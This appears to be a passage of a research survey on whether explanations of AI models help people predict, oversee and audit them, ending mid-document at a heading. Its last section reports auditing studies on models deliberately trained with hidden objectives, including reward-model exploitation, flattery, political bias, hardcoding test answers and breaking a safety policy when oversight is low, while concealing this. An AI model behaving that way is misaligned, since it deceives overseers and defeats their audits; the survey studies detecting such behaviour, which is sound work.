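Before seeing explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect of a change. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and with twenty comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. But most estimates were uncertain by around 10 points in either direction, so some methods may have helped undetected.

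The combined explanation was the longest, and students rated it among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions of the model. Students' ratings also did not indicate which explanations helped. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

A short explanation can fail to help people predict a model if it doesn't cover the new input. The model had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave one of the shortest explanations, the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then changed several words in the review, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", and the model's answer changed to negative. Anchor's rule only covered reviews that contained "bittersweet", so students couldn't use it to predict the new answer. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses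 to this example were correct after students had seen an explanation. An Anchor rule resembles a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour, because both describe conditions under which the behaviour will continue but may not identify what would stop it.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) gave people more chance to learn. Their 173 participants worked with models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people do correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. During training, participants could edit a review and watch the model's answer change as they typed. After every two training reviews, they took a test on another review without any explanation.

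One of the models was linear, meaning that it gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Researchers often regard such models as interpretable on their own. People who saw the weights during training predicted this model's output correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who saw no explanation, but the difference was not significant. None of the explanations improved predictions of BERT, a neural language model, either.

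People could predict a linear model quite well in the apartment study, but its formula had only two terms. A hotel review has many words, each with its own weight, and even someone who remembered the weights would struggle to add them up in their head. A model can therefore be simple in form and still be too long for a person to work through. This is a reason to test how much of an explanation people have to use at once, rather than whether the model belongs to an "interpretable" family.

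Arora and colleagues also found more encouraging evidence for compression. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and it gave the same answer as BERT on about 88 per cent of a large set of reviews. They then showed people the 20 words that counted most towards each answer in the linear model, and highlighted the important words in each training review. In later tests without any explanation, these people edited reviews to reverse BERT's answer and succeeded on 31.6 per cent of them, compared with 12.4 per cent for the group that never had explanations. People who had seen the highlighting without the list succeeded on 21.3 per cent, which was not reliably better than having no explanation.

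The list of forty words helped people change BERT's answers but not predict them (55.7 per cent correct, against 57.1 per cent for people without the list). To predict an answer, people had to weigh everything in the review, but to change it they only had to know a few words that would push it the right way. The list was enough for this even though it was a very short and imperfect description of BERT. So an explanation can give people some control over a model without making its behaviour predictable, and a study that measures only prediction would miss this benefit.

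### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues that distinguished between the soundness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth) of explanations of a recommendation system. The study found that completeness was important for people to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. This suggests that shortening an explanation can make a system harder to understand, even if everything left in the explanation is true.

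Errors in an explanation can make people worse at predicting a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an image classifier. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in each picture, regardless of how the classifier worked, and predicted it less well than people who had no explanation. It is less certain how much people gain from making a roughly right explanation more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes up this question, and describes the existing evidence on whether explanations help people as mixed.

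Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how readers handle information that an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk. For each kind, they asked about something the explanation stated and something it left open. For example, a chart of which measurements matter most to a model overall does not show how much each one affected a particular patient's predicted risk. A note that changing two measurements would lower a patient's predicted risk does not show that those two are the most important.

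| Explanation | Correct about what it stated |
|---|---|
| A map of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% |
| A chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% |
| A change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The structure of the whole model | 50% |

People did worse on what the explanations left open. The explanation that described a change had the best result, 39 per cent, and the other three were significantly lower. People found the map and the chart easiest to understand, but Xuan and colleagues judged them the most misleading because people so often read into them things they did not contain. People who understood the stated facts well were no better than others at recognising what the explanations left open.

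Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people were right. People who answered correctly about the stated facts were more confident than those who got them wrong, but for the missing facts, those who mistakenly thought they had an answer tended to be more confident than those who realised they did not. This last difference was reliable for two of the four explanations.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people pay too little attention when an explanation says that other causes are absent. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people supplied information they hadn't been given. Both mistakes make a short explanation riskier, since it leaves more out. Xuan and colleagues compared kinds of explanation rather than lengths, but the fullest one, which showed the structure of the whole model, was among the hardest to understand. Adding everything that a short explanation leaves out may therefore prevent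 these mistakes but make the explanation harder to understand.

### Newer studies, and the missing experiment on circuits

Studies from 2025 onwards have added more evidence about which explanations people prefer than about how well people can predict a model. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared explanations of a scheduling decision that cited two, three or four preferences of those involved. Most judged the shorter explanation easier to understand, especially when the difference in length was larger, but the study did not test their understanding.

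*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small devices. All the explanations slowed people down, but structured ones did so less than half as much as ordinary text, with no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the AI. Many people may not read long explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87 per cent of participants who saw an explanation containing an attention test failed the test. The researchers concede that they hid the test too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's initial choice.

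In a few recent experiments, people predict what a model will do. *CoAX* (2026) had 335 participants predict an AI's decisions with and without explanations of which inputs mattered. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people and language models can predict a language model better after reading its explanations of its own answers. Both compare having an explanation with having none, and neither tests the effect of length. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends this kind of test from tasks where the model chooses between labels to tasks where it writes text. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the 2025 paper found that explanations help more on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge.

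Some researchers also use a model in place of human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first, and uses the second model's improvement to estimate how useful an explanation would be to people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model did the predicting. Its predictions improved most with explanations that quoted whole sentences of evidence, and rewriting explanations more fluently did not reliably help. This suggests that an explanation can be too short, but a language model's memory is very different from a person's, so the result may not apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises the more basic problem that a language model can work out the answer without using the explanation, so a good score may be very weak evidence that the explanation is useful.

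As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether giving people a circuit helps them predict the model, or whether a minimal circuit helps more than a larger one. Gao and colleagues made successful predictions from their bracket circuit, but they had built the model and found the circuit themselves.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in models that generate images, comes close to testing whether explanations help people predict a model. In one case, the circuit implied that an intervention in the first two steps of generation would remove a cat from the picture, but that the same intervention in the next two steps would not. Annotators who did not know which intervention had produced each image found that the cat was gone in 72 per cent of the early cases and none of the later ones. This is good evidence that the circuit was right. But the annotators only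 described pictures and never saw the circuit, so their answers don't measure whether anyone would understand it.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested people only on single features from a sparse autoencoder for images. The 21 participants looked at five pictures that activated a feature, named what the pictures had in common, and then predicted how strongly other pictures would activate it. The study used only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, because these two alone took people 25 minutes on average. At that pace, twelve features would take a person two and a half hours, and that doesn't include learning how the features are connected.

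The experiment may be missing partly because of the time it takes and partly because researchers have put most of their effort into finding circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of the work of explaining what a circuit's parts do, and that tests of those explanations remain "widely understudied". The paper then tests AI agents as explainers.

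### The experiments side by side

Only the first three studies in this table varied the length of an explanation or the size of a model and measured how well people performed. Of those, only the apartment study kept the system's behaviour the same. A dash marks an outcome that was not among a study's main results.

| Study | What differed | Who took part | Speed | Satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
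| Narayanan and colleagues | Number of lines, new concepts and repeated conditions | 600 online workers recruited, 452 analysed | Slower with more of each | Lower with more lines | Small and mixed effects |
| Lage and colleagues | The same, with three tasks | 900 online workers recruited, 367 analysed | Slower, especially with new concepts | Lower with more lines or concepts | No clear effect |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight facts, formula visible or hidden | 3,800 online workers | – | – | Short visible formula best for predicting the model; visible formulas worse for noticing its mistake in three of four experiments |
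| Hase and Bansal | Five kinds of explanation, or none | 32 students | – | Ratings did not predict usefulness | Clear gains in two conditions |
| Arora and colleagues | Several kinds of explanation, or none | 173 online workers | – | – | No gain in prediction; a short word list helped people change the model's answer |
| Xuan and colleagues | Four kinds of explanation | 200 people, mostly without technical training | – | Map and chart rated easiest | Better on what the explanation stated than on what it left open |
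| *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* | Two reasons against three or four | People comparing schedules | – | Shorter preferred | Not tested |
| *Less or More* | Structured or ordinary text | Users of very small devices | Faster with structured text | Depended on when the explanation appeared | No difference in self-rated understanding |

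## Whether explanations improve decisions to rely on AI

People can predict a model's outputs well and still accept its mistakes, as they did with the short apartment formula. Most people who oversee AI at work have to accept or reject a single output, such as a bug fix or a diagnosis, and are never asked to predict one.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person does neither.

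Suppose a programmer reviews 100 bug fixes from an AI assistant. Without explanations, she accepts 70 per cent of the good fixes and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The assistant then starts adding a short explanation to every fix, and she accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones. Her acceptance has gone up by 20 points whether or not the fix works. What this does to her decisions depends on the quality of the assistant:

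| Good fixes out of 100 | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 82 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 58 |

With the best assistant, she makes more correct decisions when she sees explanations, but most of the improvement comes from deferring to a good assistant, since accepting every fix unread would have given 80 correct decisions. With explanations, she rejects 8 good fixes instead of 24 but merges 10 bad ones instead of 6. The explanations have therefore made things worse if merging a bad fix does more than four times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

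Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by its outcome. An AI system might give the same advice on two identical loan applications, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person has reason to expect the AI to do better than they would, which is fairer to the loan officer. Experimenters can still use the simpler definition, because they choose questions with known answers.

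### Explanations that raise acceptance of everything

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so they could improve just by deferring to it more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the study, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 85 to 87 per cent on the reviews and 67 per cent on the LSAT questions.

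Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. In the main study, people judging beer reviews alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 89 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent for those who also saw the words that led to its answer. On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than both unaided people and the AI alone, but adding an explanation never improved their results significantly over showing just the answer and confidence.

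On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net effect was small. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without help.

One of the researchers shortened the explanations in an LSAT preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers. People therefore read a brief, competent argument whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Nobody saw a longer version, so the experiment can't show whether brevity made the arguments for wrong answers more persuasive.

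Bansal and colleagues tested one kind of omission by showing some people only the evidence for the AI's answer and others the evidence for its second choice as well. The omission matters when a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, because a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. In a pilot study, showing evidence for both choices reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong but helped less when it was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions.

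The researchers also tried adding the opposing evidence only to answers the AI was unsure of. People then agreed with those answers less often, but they still had to work out the right ones themselves, and again their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Feeling helped and deciding well

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's answers with making decisions. It calls prediction a proxy task because researchers use it as a stand-in for the decisions they care about. People saw 24 photographs of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, explained its answers either with photographs of four plates it classed as similar or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

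In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would say. In another, 102 people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| Task and measure | Four similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
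| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Neither the prediction test nor people's preferences showed that one format would be much better for catching mistakes. People who predicted the AI's output preferred the photographs, but those who made real decisions preferred the ingredient list, even though they caught fewer mistakes with it.

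The list is arguably the more compressed explanation, because it reduces a plate of food to a few names. But lists and photographs differ in more than length, so this is only weak evidence against short explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people can't predict an AI without studying its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them to save effort. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the photographs, as people did in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more carefully. If this is right, an explanation that helps people predict a model in a study may do little for a reviewer who only glances at it.

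Explanations improved decisions overall in this experiment. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice and 74 per cent with its advice and an explanation. But the AI was far better than they were, so some of the improvement may have come from people deferring to it more.

Explanations can also make a faulty system seem more capable. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw the pictures in colour, but in half the cases the researchers secretly gave the systems black-and-white versions. They used only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in black and white. Given one picture in black and white, a system said the season was "fall" instead of "summer", and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had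 presumably guessed the green from the trees, since the version it received had no colour.

Half of the 160 participants saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw the explanations. After each question, they rated the systems from 1 to 5. When the system had seen a black-and-white picture, explanations raised its average rating for overall competence from 1.7 to 2.0 and for recognising colours from 1.7 to 2.2. People who saw explanations thought slightly better of every ability they rated, including the colour recognition the system lacked, even though the explanations were meant to help them find that fault.

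The ratings were still low because people could see that the answers were wrong, and the danger is greater when they can't. These explanations were one sentence long and easy to follow but unfaithful, so this result counts against plausible explanations more than against short ones.

### What the pooled studies show

Two large reviews by the same team combine experiments on people working with AI. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations.

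Their newer review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and points to a more favourable answer. It appeared in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 and used 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents had found and analysed. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

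The new result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers, who describe these comparisons as exploratory, tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. As the programmer example shows, an explanation can also help people do better than they would unaided just by making them defer to an AI that is better than they are. The benefit of AI was larger in experiments where the AI was better than the people. The review does not report that explanations helped people do better than the AI alone.

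Neither review separates short explanations from long ones, so the reviews can show whether having an explanation is associated with better decisions, but not how much the explanation should leave out.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Most of the explanations in these experiments gave reasons for the AI's answer but no quick way to check it. Fok and Weld think this is why the explanations rarely helped. In their view, an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

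If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check that the line never crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution takes a long time but checking one is quick.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people found it on their own. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route to its suggested exit went through a wall.

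Drawing the route did not reliably reduce over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It did in mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze alone was hard work. Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how the route appeared in the hardest mazes:

| What people saw | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| The suggested exit only | High |
| The exit and written directions ("left, left, up") | About the same |
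| The exit and the route drawn on the maze | Lower |
| The same drawing, stopping where the route hit a wall | Lower than with the exit only; no clear difference from the full drawing |
| The full drawing, turning blue after the wall | None |

The written directions contained the same steps as the drawing, but people had to trace them through the maze one at a time. Ending the drawing at the wall shortened the explanation but had no clear benefit. Changing the colour at the same point left the length unchanged, and nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. So the effort needed to find the mistake mattered more than the length of the explanation.

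Only 15 people saw the blue version and 16 the shortened one, so the results in the last two rows are tentative. Both versions also depend on software that can detect where a route crosses a wall, and that software could reject the route without a person. For most real decisions, nobody can mark the AI's mistakes in advance.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. In another study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. If an AI is wrong one time in five, always accepting its answer costs a person an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher rate. An overworked reviewer may also find that checking isn't worth the effort.

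Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 earlier results. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a benefit from explanations. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as one where the AI would have done better alone.

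### Whether compression helps with checking

Some short explanations make an AI's answer very easy to check, while others barely help. If an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, the reader can check this with one multiplication. If it says that 8,053 is prime because no prime number up to 89 divides it, the explanation is also short, true and sufficient, but checking it takes 24 divisions. Listing all 24 remainders would make the explanation much longer and save the reader only some of that work.

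Fok and Weld make a similar point with two maze examples, which they offer as predictions rather than results. They think that even if the AI draws only 90 per cent of a route, the drawing may make checking easy enough for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. If the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect a drawing of the route to the recommended exit to be little help, because people would need to see the shortest routes to all three exits to compare them.

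Compression probably helps when it removes steps the reader can easily fill in, but it hinders when it removes something the reader needs to check the AI's output, such as the alternatives to a recommended option. A tool that looks for the fewest bits or edges can't distinguish these cases, because what the reader needs depends on the decision.

Minimal circuits may not help much with everyday decisions. A small circuit might show faithfully how a coding assistant produced a bug fix, but the programmer wants to know whether the fix works. A test that fails before the change and passes after it would be more useful. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps people verify the AI's answer. They accept that faithful explanations may be more valuable for finding faults in a model or auditing it.

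An AI's explanation can occasionally expose a bad answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, since an AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who rejects the reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

### Missing information and unused information

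An explanation may fail to help because it lacks information people need, in which case someone has to add it. It may also fail because people don't use the information it contains. A better layout, fewer words or more training for readers might then help.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) test whether an explanation contains useful information by training a machine-learning program to do the participants' task. The program gets the same material a person would see, along with the correct answers to some practice questions. The researchers then test it on new questions. If it does well, the material must contain information useful for the task. If it does no better than it would without the explanation, the explanation probably adds little.

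Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, predicting a model's output, they compared the program with the students in Hase and Bansal's study. Online workers did the other two tasks, with 20 workers for each kind of material. One task was to say whether a model's output would go up if one of its inputs increased. The other was to say whether a model was trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced the real age of some high earners. The explanations included LIME and SHAP, which both score how much each input mattered to a prediction, and a GAM, a model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

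| Task | Material | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of an increase | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of an increase | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of an increase | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Faulty data | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty data | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

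On the question about an increase, SHAP barely helped the program, so training people to read SHAP scores more carefully probably wouldn't help much. LIME contained nearly everything the program needed, but people still got three questions in ten wrong. Lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason, since people had 15 practice questions and the program reached 92.9 per cent after only four. On the question about faulty data, SHAP was one of the best explanations and LIME was much weaker, so the right explanation may depend on the question.

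The method can also show how far someone could shorten an explanation before it loses information the task requires. For the faulty data, Chen and colleagues varied how many examples, each with its SHAP scores, the program received at once. It was right 63.2 per cent of the time with one example, 84 per cent with ten, 99.8 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000. Cutting the examples from 1,000 to 100 therefore lost almost none of the useful information, but cutting them to one lost most of it.

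The program can't show whether an explanation is too long for a person, because it can easily process 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues had to turn those examples into charts for their human participants, who were still right only about two-thirds of the time. They therefore recommend using the program to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. None of their three tasks involved accepting or rejecting advice, but the same approach could work for tasks that do. A program given the written maze directions would presumably learn to find the wall, which would suggest that people had the information but found it too tedious to use.

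### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and in deciding who gets credit. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected behaviour. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, and override or stop the system when necessary. Each requirement applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances.

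Article 14 does not require overseers to know how a system works inside, and it sets no length for explanations. It mentions interpretation tools as something that may help people read the output. But giving overseers an explanation would not by itself show that they understand a system's limitations. In Sieker and colleagues' study, some systems worked in black and white. People who saw explanations rated these systems higher at recognising colours than people who saw only the answers did.

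Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should therefore take the date from the latest consolidated version of the Act, not the 2024 text.

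## Whether internal evidence helps audits and release decisions

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour, or a panel deciding on a release, has no single answer to check, unlike a person who receives one answer from an AI and can often check it. Researchers often cite audits and release decisions to justify their work on circuits. In most experiments so far, though, the auditors were AI agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about human readers.

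### A model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of human auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the model's training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from the harmless (higher scores for recipes with chocolate) to the dangerous (lower scores for advice to see a doctor). Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal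 that it was doing so. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate in recipes, but it was harder to discover that dozens of such oddities all served the aim of getting high scores from a flawed reward model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. Those successes did not necessarily come from looking inside the network. They also describe a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked partly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

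Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test for AI auditors.

### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expect. For each behaviour, some copies learned it from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

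The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI judged at least one of them right. This standard is generous because a person who received ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right.

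In a post from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate at about 37 per cent with chat alone and above 50 per cent with the best prompting tools. The paper gives slightly different figures:

| What the AI auditor had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
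| Many answers whose first words another AI had supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second AI wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them on the model and gave the auditor the results. When the auditor had to use the same tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

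None of the three best tools uses information from inside the network. The five that do raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

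The way a model was trained affected the AI auditor's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that hardest type. The plain-text tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a text resembles how those models learned their behaviour.

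Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future system with a real hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases. They also point out that a behaviour instilled by brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a network than one that develops gradually, so even their hardest models may be too easy to audit.

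### Finding evidence and using it

In one case, a list of features did lead the AI auditor to the hidden behaviour. The model showed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. On one version of the model, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder tool. The tool listed the features that were most active on 50 ordinary prompts. These included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

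The list worked as a compressed explanation, even though it contained no circuit and did not explain how the model produced its opinions. It only suggested a topic, and the proof came from the model's own answers. Other tools worked better on this model. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools led to success in 15.

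More often, a tool produced relevant evidence and the auditor still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes:

- The auditor underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never tried it. When it could supply the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.
- Noisy evidence distracted the auditor. With the summaries of test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of those runs pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.
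- The auditor failed to turn evidence into the right guess. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the feature list mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

The first problem is the easiest to fix, since software can run the tool automatically. The other two are more relevant to compressed explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of the internal tools too long and noisy for their agents and had to filter it in several stages, so some compression was necessary. But the conversation summaries were already short and readable, and they still narrowed the auditor's search in the wrong direction. A summary's usefulness depends on what was selected for it, and these summaries came from test scenarios that mostly concerned sabotage.

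A human auditor might do better or worse. An experienced programmer who saw "competitive programming" in a feature list might immediately think of rigged tests, but would probably tire long before reading thousands of sampled answers. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. People can probably also miss an answer that their tool contains. In earlier experiments with LIME, they missed much of what a simple program could extract from the same explanations.

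### Rules with known answers

An auditor doesn't need to look inside a model if asking it questions produces truthful explanations. A test that ignores this may overstate an internal tool's value by counting discoveries that the auditor could have made just by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate what internal tools reveal from what questioning reveals.

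Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by following a hidden rule. Each model saw ten facts about, for example, a car for sale, but its rule used only one to four of them. In another scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and did so, for example, when oversight was low, there was no logging and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

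Again, the auditor was an AI. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. These are the percentages it predicted correctly:

| What the AI auditor had besides ten decisions | Models that learned no explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
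| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching reliably helped the auditor. Gradients estimate how much the answer would change if an input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. Circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

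Even the useful tools did not help much. A simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees it found that fit the ten examples scored 77.1 per cent on the models without explanations, nearly as well as the AI auditor did with gradients. The program had the advantage of having the rule's form built in, but it used no information from inside the model. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to improve the tools for about 25 hours. It tried 78 variants and gained only one or two points of accuracy over relevance patching.

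### Why only some tools helped

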